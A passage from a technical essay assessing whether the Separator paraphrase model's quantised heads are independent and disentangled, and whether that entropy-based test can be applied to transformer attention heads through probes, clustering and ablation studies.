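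Predicting the codes one after another would avoid the problem. A network that chose 5 for head D, and then chose head E's code with that in mind, would pick 1 or 2. This approach requires no assumption of independence, because for any two codes

$$P(q_D, q_E \mid X) = P(q_D \mid X)\, P(q_E \mid q_D, X)$$

HRQ-VAE predicts its three levels in this way, and four successive choices among 256 codes would have been feasible for Separator too.

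### Independence given the input and across the corpus

Hosking and Lapata's printed formula leaves out the input, so it reads as a claim that the codes are independent across the whole corpus. Their network needs the codes to be independent among the forms that suit a single input. Either kind of independence can hold without the other, as two invented cases show:

| Forms that suit half of the inputs | Forms that suit the other half | Across the corpus | Given the input |
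|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | Dependent | Independent |
| (1, 1) or (2, 2) | (1, 2) or (2, 1) | Independent | Dependent |

In the top row, the two heads always have the same code, but predicting them separately does no harm because the input determines both codes. In the bottom row, all four combinations are equally common in the corpus, so knowing only one code doesn't help predict the other. But for any particular input, choosing the two codes separately gives an unsuitable combination half the time.

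Hosking and Lapata's own examples suggest that the codes are not independent given the input. The moose cluster has four questions:

| Question | Question word | Prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|
| What is the weight of an average moose? | what | yes |
| Average weight of the moose? | none | yes |
| How much do moose weigh? | how | no |
| How heavy is a moose? | how | no |

In this cluster, the "how" questions have no prepositional phrase and the other two do. If head 2 encodes the question word and head 3 the prepositional phrase, as Hosking and Lapata believe, then you can tell from head 2's code whether there is a prepositional phrase. If the question word and the presence of a prepositional phrase were chosen independently, a quarter of the questions would combine "how" with a prepositional phrase. Some of these would work, such as "How much is the weight of a moose?", but others would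 not. Similarly, in the parrot cluster, "What country do parrots live in?" needs "in", but "Where do parrots naturally live?" does not.

These are only two clusters, which Hosking and Lapata chose as illustrations, but the reason for the dependence is general. Grammar links the features of a question, so heads that specialise in those features will be linked too, and their specialisation can be evidence against independence.

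Per-head entropy measures neither kind of independence, because each score depends only on one head's codes and one property. For example, shuffling head 3's codes within each group of questions that have the same values for all four properties leaves all 16 entropy scores unchanged, but it can change how strongly head 3 depends on the other heads.

### Heads that copy and heads that have to match

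Two small examples show how far entropy and independence can diverge. Each has 100 questions, half "what" and half "how", and heads D and E have only two codes each:

| Codes of D and E | Copying heads | Matching heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50 "what" | 25 "how" |
| 1, 2 | – | 25 "what" |
| 2, 1 | – | 25 "what" |
| 2, 2 | 50 "how" | 25 "how" |
| Entropy of the question word given one code | 0 bits | 1 bit |
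| Entropy of the question word given both codes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information between the heads | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The copying heads, D and E, both have perfect scores because either code determines the question word. But their codes are always the same, so the heads are as dependent as two-valued codes can be. They also aren't disentangled, because both encode the question word. Replacing only one code would give the decoder a combination that never occurs in the data.

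Whenever two heads both predict the same property well, they must share information. If the scores are weighted means, they set a minimum for how much:

$$I(Q_D; Q_E) \ge I(F; Q_D) + I(F; Q_E) - H(F)$$

Low entropies can prove that two heads are dependent. For example, if a property has a base-rate entropy of 2 bits and each of the two heads reduces it by 1.5 bits, the heads share at least $1.5 + 1.5 - 2 = 1$ bit of information.

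Low entropy can't prove that Separator's heads are independent, even if each head specialises in a different property and those properties are unrelated. A head with 256 codes can carry up to 8 bits, and the wh-word accounts for at most 2.81 of them. A head that determined the wh-word could therefore carry more than 5 bits about other things, and another head could carry that same additional information.

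The matching heads are the opposite case. All four combinations of codes are equally common, so the heads are independent. The question word is "how" when the codes match and "what" when they differ. Each code occurs with 25 "what" and 25 "how" questions, so each head scores 1 bit, the worst possible. Independent heads can therefore still be entangled, since neither code alone gives any information about the question word. Separator's heads could jointly encode length in this way, although real codes are unlikely to show such a clean pattern.

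### When one head predicts two properties

Head 2 is the best predictor of both the wh-word and fronting. It may encode both, or it may encode only the wh-word and predict fronting because the two properties are correlated.

The definitions alone make some correlation likely. Paralex contains yes-or-no questions, such as "Are nightshade berries edible?", which have no wh-word to put first. Hosking doesn't specify how the fronting label treats them. Suppose 90 of 100 questions begin with a wh-word, and the other ten have none and count as not fronted. Fronting then has a base-rate entropy of 0.469 bits. A head that encodes only the wh-word removes all of it, so it scores perfectly on both properties.

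The same problem arises with images. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) gives the example of a representation of fruit, with one part for shape and another for colour. A banana-shaped fruit is probably yellow, so even a perfectly disentangled shape part carries information about colour. Definitions that allow each part to carry information about only one property would not count this representation as disentangled.

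Almudévar and Ortega's alternative is to fix the value of the main property and check whether the part still reveals anything about the others. For head 2, the condition is

$$I(Q_2; \text{fronting} \mid \text{wh-word}) = 0$$

One could test this by taking only the "what" questions and measuring whether head 2's code still predicts fronting, then doing the same for each other wh-word. If the code never predicts fronting among questions with the same wh-word, the wh-word explains head 2's low entropy on fronting. If it does, head 2 also carries information about position. The same test would show whether head 3 predicts prepositional phrases only because they are more common in some types of question.

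### The evidence for separating meaning from form

Hosking and Lapata call their representations disentangled in two places, once to mean that meaning is separated from form and once to mean that the four heads are separated from each other. They tested the first claim directly, but their only evidence for the second was the entropy figure.

For the direct test, they grouped the test questions, which Hosking says came from Paralex, into clusters with the same meaning and, separately, into clusters with the same template. They took one question at random from each cluster and found the other test question whose encoding had the highest cosine similarity to its own. The search succeeded if that question came from the same cluster.

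For comparison, they ran the test on a model with a similar architecture that had learned only from pairs of paraphrases, with no exemplars to indicate form. They cut its encoding into the same two groups of slices. The table shows how often the search succeeded:

| Model and encoding | Same meaning | Same template |
|---|---|---|
| Separator, meaning | 0.944 | 0.053 |
| Separator, form | 0.065 | 0.866 |
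| Separator, both | 0.307 | 0.849 |
| Comparison model, "meaning" slices | 0.943 | 0.096 |
| Comparison model, "form" slices | 0.952 | 0.092 |
| Comparison model, both | 0.960 | 0.096 |

This is strong evidence that the training scheme separates meaning from form. In the comparison model, both groups of slices find paraphrases equally well, so dividing the encoding into slices does not by itself create the separation. Separator's meaning encoding finds paraphrases as reliably as the comparison model does, so the separation hardly reduces performance on this task.

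The separation may still be incomplete, because a search for the nearest question detects what dominates an encoding and can miss weaker information. Separator's form encoding finds a paraphrase 6.5% of the time, whereas a random choice from the 182,818 test questions would find one about 0.003% of the time. The search may find some of these paraphrases because they share the question's template, but the form encoding may also contain some meaning. The template clusters also define form the same way as the training exemplars, so the test can't show whether the encoding captures form in any other sense.

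The retrieval test provides no evidence about individual heads, because it compares questions by their whole form encoding, which joins the vectors of all four heads. Cutting the same encoding into two or eight pieces instead of four would not change the cosine between any two questions. The results would be the same whether each head held one property or every property was spread across all four.

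### What the generation scores can tell us

If the codes depend on each other, predicting them separately should make the paraphrases worse. Paraphrases on Paralex score about 15 iBLEU points lower with predicted codes (14.84) than with borrowed ones (29.99), but at least two causes besides the independence assumption contribute to this gap.

The predictor may choose poorly even for one head at a time. Hosking and Lapata describe it as relatively simple and suggest that a more powerful one could close the gap. The borrowed codes also reveal the form of a reference paraphrase, which no predictor could know from the input. This matters because about 12 of the 15 points come from greater overlap with the references, and only about three from less copying of the input. Even a perfect predictor would lose points if it chose a valid form that is not in the references.

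HRQ-VAE was meant to make the codes easier to predict, and it did have higher scores. Hosking's thesis compares the models on Paralex, Quora and MSCOCO, a set of image captions, with $\alpha = 0.8$ throughout:

| Dataset | Separator, predicted | Separator, borrowed | HRQ-VAE, predicted | HRQ-VAE, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralex | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 34.8 |
| Quora | 14.5 | 27.4 | 18.4 | 33.0 |
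| MSCOCO | 13.9 | 28.6 | 19.0 | 26.1 |

On Paralex, HRQ-VAE scores 2.9 points better than Separator with predicted codes but 1.9 points worse with borrowed ones. Its codes therefore seem to describe form less fully but to be easier to predict, which fits the explanation that predicting dependent codes separately hurt Separator's results. The pattern is the same on MSCOCO. On Quora, however, HRQ-VAE is better with both kinds of codes, and the gap between predicted and borrowed codes is larger for HRQ-VAE (14.6 points) than for Separator (12.9).

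These comparisons can't isolate the effect of dependence because too much else changed. HRQ-VAE has far fewer codes to choose from, which makes each choice easier regardless of how the codes are related. It also learns its codebooks by a different method, combines their vectors differently, and searches over several likely combinations of codes. Hosking and colleagues tested versions without some of these features, but did not report one that predicted the three codes separately.

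They also do not report how they established that Separator's codes are dependent. Hosking is more cautious in one place in the thesis, writing that the independences between the codes "are unknown". Elsewhere, Hosking writes that the codes are "not guaranteed to be disentangled" and that they mix high-level and detailed features of form. This makes it hard to justify treating head 2 as a clean control for the high-level structure of a question, as is done in the 2021 analysis.

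### The case for partial structure

Hosking and Lapata's overall conclusion in 2021 was more modest than "independence" suggests. They wrote that they could identify some high-level properties in the codes, but that "further work is needed to learn interpretable syntactic encodings". In the thesis, Hosking changed the last phrase to "interpretable and disentangled" encodings and described Separator as having "some degree of interpretability".

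The evidence supports the claim that heads specialise to some degree. Different heads are the best predictors of the wh-word and of prepositional phrases, even though the training objective doesn't require the heads to divide up the properties. Knowing which head to examine for a property would be useful even if that head also carried other information.

Predicting the codes separately can also be useful when they are not quite independent. Separator scored 14.84 on Paralex, the highest of any system in the 2021 comparison that did not borrow a form. The next best system, which represents a sentence as an unordered set of words, scored 13.71. Human judges also found that Separator varied the wording more than the three other systems they rated, and preserved the meaning better than two of them. Assuming independence was therefore good enough for a working paraphraser, although these results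 do not test whether the codes were independent.

In *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, a survey of models that compress and reconstruct text, Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) list Separator among models that separate syntax from meaning, and list a different model under individual syntactic factors. This classification fits the evidence above. They also set two conditions for controlling one factor, neither of which predictive entropy tests. After an intervention, the chosen property must take its new value with high probability, and the other properties must change by no more than a small amount.

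### Scores for the whole table of heads and properties

Research on disentanglement has produced several scores that combine all the heads and properties, including three that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. Their disentanglement score is high when each part of a representation is important for only one property, and their completeness score is high when each property relies on only one part. Their informativeness score measures how well all the parts together predict the properties. Completeness here differs from completeness in V-measure, which concerns codes within one head. Other researchers call the disentanglement and completeness scores modularity and compactness, which avoids the confusion.

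The scores start from a table $R$ that gives the importance of each head $h$ for each property $p$. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) gives the completeness of a property as

$$C_p = 1 - \frac{H(\tilde{R}_{\cdot p})}{\log K}, \qquad \tilde{R}_{hp} = \frac{R_{hp}}{\sum_{h'} R_{h'p}}$$

where $K$ is here the number of heads. $\tilde{R}_{hp}$ is head $h$'s share of the total importance for property $p$, so $C_p$ is 1 if one head has all of it and 0 if all heads have equal shares. The disentanglement score does the same calculation for each head across the properties. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating representations, weights each head by its total importance when averaging, so heads that carry little information count for less.

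The mutual information gap is simpler. For each property, one takes the head with the most information about it, subtracts the information in the second-best head, and divides by the base-rate entropy:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{I(F_p; Q_{\text{best}}) - I(F_p; Q_{\text{second}})}{H(F_p)}$$

$P$ is the number of properties. The gap would be zero for the copying heads, which have perfect entropies despite their duplication. But the gap measures only compactness, so a head that encoded every property by itself could have a perfect score.

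InfoMEC suits Separator particularly well, because its developers designed it with quantised representations in mind. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, start from the normalised mutual information $N_{ph} = I(F_p; Q_h)/H(F_p)$, which is the homogeneity of head $h$ for property $p$. With $H$ heads, their modularity score is

$$\text{InfoM} = \left( \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\max_p N_{ph}}{\sum_p N_{ph}} - \frac{1}{P} \right) \Big/ \left( 1 - \frac{1}{P} \right)$$

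Modularity is 1 if each head has information about only one property and 0 if each head has equal information about all of them. Compactness is 1 if only one head has information about each property and 0 if all heads have equal information about it. Explicitness measures how well a linear model predicts the properties from all the heads together.

An invented table shows what these scores would add. It agrees with what Hosking and Lapata reported about each head, but the values are made up:

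| | Wh-word | Fronting | Length | Prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Head 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The compactness is 0.42 and the mutual information gap is 0.375, but the modularity is only 0.20. Heads 1 and 4 do not specialise in any property, and head 2 specialises equally in two. So the heads can be poorly disentangled even when three of the four properties each have a clear leading head.

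The choice of properties affects the result too. If we remove fronting from the table, modularity rises to 0.31, although the model is the same. This is a problem if head 2 predicts fronting only through its correlation with the wh-word. InfoMEC assumes that the properties are independent, which is reasonable for artificial images but not for questions.

Almudévar and Ortega tested several scores on artificial data with four properties, whose correlation they could adjust. Even when each part of the representation depended on only one property, the mutual information gap and a standard modularity score fell short of 1 if the properties were strongly correlated. Two scores of their own, minimality and sufficiency, reached 1 at every level of correlation. For discrete codes, these are the same ratios as Rosenberg and Hirschberg's completeness and homogeneity, so Separator's count tables would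 be enough to calculate them. Minimality therefore has the same drawback as completeness. It is low for any head that carries a lot of other information, even about an unlisted property.

Hsu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that discrete codes do not guarantee modularity. Across four sets of images with known properties, an ordinary vector-quantised model had an average modularity of 0.58, compared with 0.40 for a model with no quantisation. Their model, which gives each part a separate codebook of ten single numbers and strongly penalises large network weights, reached 0.76. Modularity fell to 0.68 when all parts shared one codebook, and to 0.63 when the penalty was removed. Separator also has separate codebooks, which may help, but results from images with independent properties may not apply to questions.

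*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) uses InfoMEC to evaluate another quantised model and prioritises modularity over compactness, because a model with more parts than properties can't score perfectly on both. Separator has four heads and four listed properties, so this limit would not apply if every head were in use.

There is also a precedent for text. In *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, Felhi (2023) scored how well the variables in a sentence representation separated core syntactic roles, such as subject and object. Felhi scored the encoder and decoder separately, counted how many roles were in different variables, and measured how concentrated each role was in one variable. The results are averages over five experiments, with standard deviations. Felhi also swapped single variables between sentences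 to see which role changed. Hosking and Lapata calculated no such scores for Separator.

### Measuring dependence between the heads

Modularity, compactness and the mutual information gap still compare one head with one property at a time. None of them would detect the question word in the matching heads, because each head alone has no information about it. A linear model of both heads would miss it too, since it adds a separate contribution for each code and can't represent whether the codes match. Detecting it requires counting question words for each pair of codes.

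Testing Hosking and Lapata's original claim would therefore require measurements between heads as well as a head-by-property table:

1. **Heads and properties.** Publish the normalised information for all 16 combinations of head and property. Where one head leads on two properties, repeat the calculation with one property held fixed.
2. **Pairs of heads across the corpus.** Calculate the mutual information between the codes of each of the six pairs of heads. Zero for every pair would support independence across the corpus, though three or four heads could still depend on each other jointly.
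3. **Pairs of heads given the input.** Within each paraphrase cluster, count how many pairs of questions have the same codes on both heads. Then shuffle one head's codes within the cluster and count again. If the real count is consistently higher, the codes are dependent given the input.

As an example of the last test, suppose a cluster of four paraphrases has the codes (1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 2). Two pairs of questions agree on both heads. After shuffling, the average number of such pairs is only two thirds. One cluster is weak evidence, but Paralex's training set has more than 220,000 clusters.

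The training set is also better for estimating the mutual information between heads. Two heads have 65,536 possible pairs of codes, so the Paralex test set has fewer than three questions per pair. If all the codes were equally common, chance would add roughly 0.26 bits of apparent mutual information on the test set and about 0.03 bits on the training set.

*LatentVerse* includes total correlation, a measure of dependence among all parts of a representation at once. For Separator it would be

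$$\text{TC} = \sum_{h=1}^{4} H(Q_h) - H(Q_1, Q_2, Q_3, Q_4)$$

The total correlation is zero only if all four heads are independent across the corpus, but simple counting can't estimate it here. Four independent heads that used all their codes equally would have a joint entropy of 32 bits. With 1,450,759 training questions, the measured joint entropy can't exceed 20.5 bits, so the total correlation would appear to be at least 11.5 bits even though it was actually zero.

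One could test whether the dependence matters for paraphrasing by keeping Separator's encoder, codebooks and decoder and retraining only the code predictor. One version would predict the four codes separately, and another of similar size would predict them one after another. Any consistent difference in iBLEU would come from how the predictor handles dependence between the codes. The comparison with HRQ-VAE could not isolate this effect.

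## Can the test be applied to ordinary attention heads in language models?

The test cannot be applied to attention heads in its original form, because it groups questions by code and an attention head assigns no codes. An attention head outputs a vector of continuous numbers, and two different questions almost never produce the same vector. A count table with one row per vector would have about one question in each row, so every row would have zero entropy for every property, even properties unrelated to the head.

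An attention head also produces a separate vector for every token, so anyone adapting the test has to pick one token, such as the last, or average over all of them. Clustering the resulting vectors or training a classifier on them can then substitute for the missing code. Both methods give a score in bits, but its meaning differs slightly from that of Separator's score.

### Clustering a head's outputs

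The usual clustering method, k-means, places $K$ centres to minimise the total squared distance between each vector and its nearest centre. The index of the nearest centre then serves as the vector's code, and the rest of the test is counting. Separator's codebook lookup also picks the nearest vector.

Separator's decoder receives only the codebook vectors, so training has to put into the codes whatever the decoder needs from the exemplar. In a language model, by contrast, later layers receive the head's full output, and nothing in training encourages that output to form clusters. Any clusters found in it will reflect whatever varies most, which may not be the property of interest.

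Suppose a head's output has two numbers. The first is 10 for long questions and −10 for short ones. The second is 1 for "how" questions and −1 for "what" questions. All four combinations are equally common. With $K = 2$, k-means splits the questions by length, because that leaves an average squared distance of 1 from the cluster centres, while splitting by question word would leave 100. Each cluster is then half "how" and half "what", so the entropy of the question word is 1 bit, the worst possible score. With $K = 4$, each combination gets its own cluster, and the entropy for the same head is zero.

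A cluster number $C$ is calculated from the vector $V$, so it can't contain more information about a property $F$ than the vector does:

$$H(F \mid C) \ge H(F \mid V)$$

A low score on well-filled clusters therefore shows that the head's output contains the information, but a high score may only mean that the clustering discarded it. One could check whether the clusters preserve what the model uses by replacing each output with its cluster centre and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. Separator doesn't need this check because it already makes this replacement.

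### Training a classifier on a head's outputs

For a head with 64 output numbers and seven question types, a linear probe has 455 parameters: 64 weights and a constant for each type. Its cross-entropy is an upper bound on the conditional entropy $H(F \mid V)$, because errors in the probe's probabilities can only add to it. Subtracting the cross-entropy from the base-rate entropy therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

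$$I(F; V) \ge H(F) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

With a base rate of 1.295 bits, a cross-entropy of 0.8 bits shows that the head's output carries at least 0.495 bits about the question word. The cross-entropy has to be measured on new questions, because a probe can memorise the answers to its training questions and score close to zero even if the vectors are random.

The bound doesn't show which of two heads carries more information. If a second head has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits, it carries at least 0.695 bits, but the first head may carry just as much in a form that the probe handles badly. By Pimentel and colleagues' argument about continuous vectors, the true conditional entropy is probably close to zero for most heads, since nearly every question has its own vector. Differences in cross-entropy between heads then reflect how easily a particular kind of probe can extract the property. That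 is still worth knowing if every head gets the same kind of probe. A linear probe is a reasonable choice because later layers also apply linear maps to their inputs. In the two-number example, it would identify the question word perfectly, regardless of length.

### Attention entropy measures something else

Studies of attention heads often report an entropy for each head, but it is usually attention entropy. If a head gives token $j$ the attention weight $a_j$, its attention entropy is

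$$H_{\text{attention}} = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights is zero when the head attends to a single token and highest when it attends equally to all tokens. It describes where the head's input comes from but doesn't measure which properties its output predicts.

Two imaginary heads in a model's first layer show the difference between attention entropy and predictive entropy. One always puts all its weight on the question mark. Its attention entropy is zero, but its output is nearly the same for every question, so it barely reduces uncertainty about the question word. The other spreads its weight evenly over the eight tokens of a question. Its attention entropy is 3 bits, the maximum, but its output averages information from every token, so a probe may well be able to tell whether one of them was "how".

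Attention entropy also differs from output entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 97,995 tokens of mathematical reasoning and found a correlation of −0.19, so either quantity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Words like "Maybe" and "Wait" were hard to predict even though attention was concentrated, while "divide" and "minus" were easy to predict although attention was widely spread. Training on the fifth of tokens with the highest output entropy gave an average benchmark score of 34.35, almost the same as training on all of them (34.39). Training on the fifth with the highest attention entropy gave an average of 22.10, and five of eight runs collapsed. However, the paper averaged the attention weights over all the heads in a layer, so its correlation does not describe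 single heads.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) compared two entropies head by head in *Induction Meets Biology*, a study of how protein models fill in a hidden amino acid in a repeated stretch of a protein. One was attention entropy. For the other, which they call vocabulary entropy, they multiplied a head's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, converted the scores into probabilities, and took the entropy. A low value means that the head's output, taken by itself, puts most of the probability on a few tokens.

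They sorted 149 heads of the model ESM-3 into three groups. Both entropies run from 0 to 1:

| Group of heads | Heads | Attention entropy | Vocabulary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend at a fixed distance | 99 | 0.324 | 0.478 |
| Attend to the matching place in the other copy | 7 | 0.537 | 0.150 |
| Attend to particular amino acids | 43 | 0.765 | 0.564 |

The heads with the most concentrated attention are not the ones whose outputs favour the fewest tokens. In a second model, ESM-C, the groups rank in the same order as in the first on each measure. Pomerants and colleagues used both entropies, among other features, to form the groups, so we would expect some difference between the groups, but the two rankings did not have to differ.

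Vocabulary entropy is closer to Hosking and Lapata's measure because it concerns a head's output, but it still isn't predictive entropy. A head that favoured the same amino acid in every protein would have a vocabulary entropy near zero and carry no information about the protein. The table sets out the four quantities:

| Quantity | Uncertainty about | A low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | Which token a head attends to | Attention is on few tokens |
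| Output entropy | The model's next token | The model favours few tokens |
| Vocabulary entropy | The token that one head's output favours | The head favours few tokens |
| Predictive entropy | A labelled property, given a head's code | The code nearly determines the property |

HeadEntropy, yet another measure, is the spread of attention averaged over heads. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) used it in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Across five models and five datasets, it scored 0.736, compared with 0.646 for output entropy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result doesn't show whether heads specialise in linguistic properties.

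### From attention patterns to outputs

Early work often inferred a head's role from what it attended to. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, built translation models whose heads could give irrelevant words a weight of exactly zero, which made the patterns easier to read. They measured how much the heads in a layer differ by taking the entropy of the heads' average attention and subtracting the average of their separate entropies:

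$$\text{JS} = H\Big(\frac{1}{H_n}\sum_{h} p_h\Big) - \frac{1}{H_n}\sum_{h} H(p_h)$$

$p_h$ is head $h$'s set of attention weights and $H_n$ is the number of heads. The formula has the same form as mutual information, total entropy minus average conditional entropy, but it measures how much knowing the head reduces uncertainty about which token is attended to. Sparse attention increased this diversity among heads.

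One head in this work attends from question words to the question mark. This pattern does not show that the head distinguishes "what" from "how", though it makes the head look like an obvious candidate for a "question head". Information from a question mark could help a translation model tell questions from statements, but it would not reduce uncertainty about the wh-word in Separator's datasets, because every item in them is a question.

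Jo and Myaeng (2020), in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, trained a linear classifier directly on the output of every head in seven models, including BERT, GPT-2 and ELECTRA, for ten properties of sentences. Each property had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. For BERT they used the head's output at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and for GPT-2 they used the output at the last token.

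They present the accuracies of single heads as heat maps without figures, as Hosking does for Separator. For length and the depth of the parse tree, the best heads were mostly in the lower layers. For whether the subject is singular or plural, they were in the middle. Jo and Myaeng then joined the outputs of the 12 best heads for each property and compared them with whole layers. These are some of the results for the smaller BERT model, in per cent:

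| Property | Classes | Last layer | Best layer | Best 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 | 58.0 | 87.8 | 95.0 |
| Depth of parse tree | 8 | 29.8 | 31.7 | 38.3 |
| Top-level phrases | 20 | 69.8 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| Number of the subject | 2 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Swapped clauses | 2 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 74.6 |

Twelve heads together output 768 numbers, the same as one layer, so the improvement does not come from giving the classifier more inputs. Jo and Myaeng chose the heads on separate validation data, which guards against picking heads that did well on the test sentences by luck. The results show that some heads are much more useful than others for a given property, but not that any one head is enough.

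Accuracy says less about entropy than cross-entropy would. Fano's inequality gives the weaker bound that is available from an error rate $e$ and a number of classes $m$:

$$H(F \mid V) \le -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) + e\log_2(m-1)$$

For length, an error rate of 5% means the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.40 bits, out of a possible 2.58. For tree depth, an error rate of 61.7% means it is at most 2.69 bits out of a possible 3, so this limit rules out very little. Publishing the probes' cross-entropies would have made the results easier to compare with Hosking and Lapata's.

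### Grammaticality and GPT-2 XL

The later study *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested where heads attend instead of what they output. It used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". BLiMP has 67 tasks with 1,000 pairs each. For individual heads of GPT-2 XL, the researchers trained a classifier on the head's full table of attention weights to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

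Most single heads had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) below 0.8. The score exceeded 0.9 when the attention weights of a layer's heads were joined together. He and colleagues infer that each head captures part of the syntactic information. That is plausible, but the combined classifier also had many times more inputs, so part of the gain may come from its greater capacity. Some heads did well on all 12 types of grammatical phenomenon, which suggests general usefulness more than specialisation.

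He and colleagues also tested a baseline that averages the GloVe vectors of the words in each sentence, ignoring word order and context. It scored above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 tasks, so they left those tasks out of their closer analysis of GPT-2 XL. This matters for applying Hosking and Lapata's test to attention heads, because averaged word vectors would probably predict the wh-word well too. The wh-word is in the input, so any head that attends to it can copy it, and low entropy would show little about grammar. For Separator, the wh-word is a more meaningful property, because each question has to pass through four codes and most other details of its wording are lost.

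Probes for syntax have other known weaknesses. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that they can rely on shallow cues and fail on sentences of nonsense words, where grammar is the only cue left. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probing for syntax "fails to explain performance" on targeted tests of grammar. Both papers concern representations larger than a single head, but a probe on one head has the same weaknesses.

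### Removing and editing heads

Other studies change heads and observe the effect, which tests whether the model uses them. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, did this for the 67 BLiMP tasks in BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each. They first adapted each model to judge which of two sentences is grammatical. A head's Shapley value is the average gain in accuracy from switching the head on, taken over many different sets of other active heads:

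$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{A \in Q} \big[ V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A) \big]$$

$V(A)$ is the accuracy with only the heads in $A$ switched on, and $Q$ is the collection of sets. There are far too many sets to try, so Fekete and Bjerva sampled them.

Shapley values give credit to heads that work together. In the earlier pair of matching heads, the codes reveal the question word only when both are known. Guesses are right half the time with either head missing and always right with both. The first head switched on adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25 when averaged over both orders. But two heads that each encode the question word perfectly also get 0.25, because only the first one switched on adds anything. The values therefore show that both heads matter, but not whether the information depends on having both or is duplicated in each.

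Fekete and Bjerva grouped the tasks by their Shapley values and found that six of ten groups largely matched between the two models. One group consists mostly of sentences with wh-clauses, such as "Brett knew what many waiters find". Of these studies, this one comes closest to examining question type, but its labels mark whether a sentence is grammatical, not which wh-word it contains.

Fekete and Bjerva then switched off the ten most important heads for each task, 7% of the total. In three of BERT's six shared groups, this reduced accuracy significantly more on other tasks in the same group than on tasks outside it. Only two of 125 random groups showed such a difference, so the result is unlikely to be chance. But BERT's groups are not very stable. When they repeated the clustering, the new groups matched the reported ones with an average purity of 0.50, compared with 0.28 for random groups.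 RoBERTa's groups were more stable, at 0.77. They also note that setting a head's output to zero gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, which can do damage unrelated to the head's role.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used word lists to choose heads, much as QT used keywords. A language model has a learned direction for each word it can output. From the directions for a list of words, such as country names, they picked the one that best matched a head's outputs over many prompts, subtracted what it explained, and repeated this, typically 50 times. A head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen directions together explain. They then reversed the sign of the highest-scoring heads' outputs.

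Reversing eight of Mistral-7B's heads (0.8%) noticeably reduced its performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler score reduced performance equally on both kinds of question, so the selection method mattered. In LLaVA, a model that describes images, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from captions, while a standard caption score stayed above 80% of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five produced over 60% more colour words.

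This is good evidence that a few heads can have a targeted effect. But the concepts are topics and types of word in the model's output, whereas Hosking and Lapata's properties describe the form of the input. Searching with a list of question words would find heads that make the model more likely to write "how", but these may not be the heads that detect "how" in the user's input.

Newer work has found heads that affect word order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examines translation in three multilingual models. French puts "green" after "car" and Dutch puts it before, so the next word in an unfinished translation shows which order the model follows. The experiment replaces one head's output on a French prompt with its output on a Dutch prompt, then measures whether the model now favours the adjective as the next word.

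In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, one head in the critical layer had a much larger effect on word order than the others, with little effect on the choice of language. In mGPT, the effect was spread over several heads, and the strongest also affected the language. These comparisons are relative to the average head in the layer, and the absolute effects are modest. Even replacing a whole layer's output raised the probability of a word with the new order but the old language by at most 0.10 on average. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) reports that masking heads revealed some specific to English, some specific to Hindi and some that serve both, but it concerns languages rather than grammatical properties.

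The word-order heads also show how clustering can mislead. *Separating Syntax from Language* averages the head's outputs for each target language and compares the averages. Languages with the same word order did not have more similar averages, even though the head affects word order. Someone who only clustered these outputs could easily conclude that the head had nothing to do with word order. As in the two-number example, larger differences may hide a small one that later layers can still use. Averages for a few languages are a coarse test, and a linear probe might find what they miss.

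### Why a head may be the wrong unit

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model spreads a feature over several attention heads and uses each head for several features, which lets it represent more features than it has heads. If this is right, the question of what a single head specialises in may have no good answer, just as no single code reveals the question word in the matching heads.

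The design of a transformer makes this possible. The output of an attention layer for token $t$ is a sum over its heads:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_h W_h\, o_{h,t}$$

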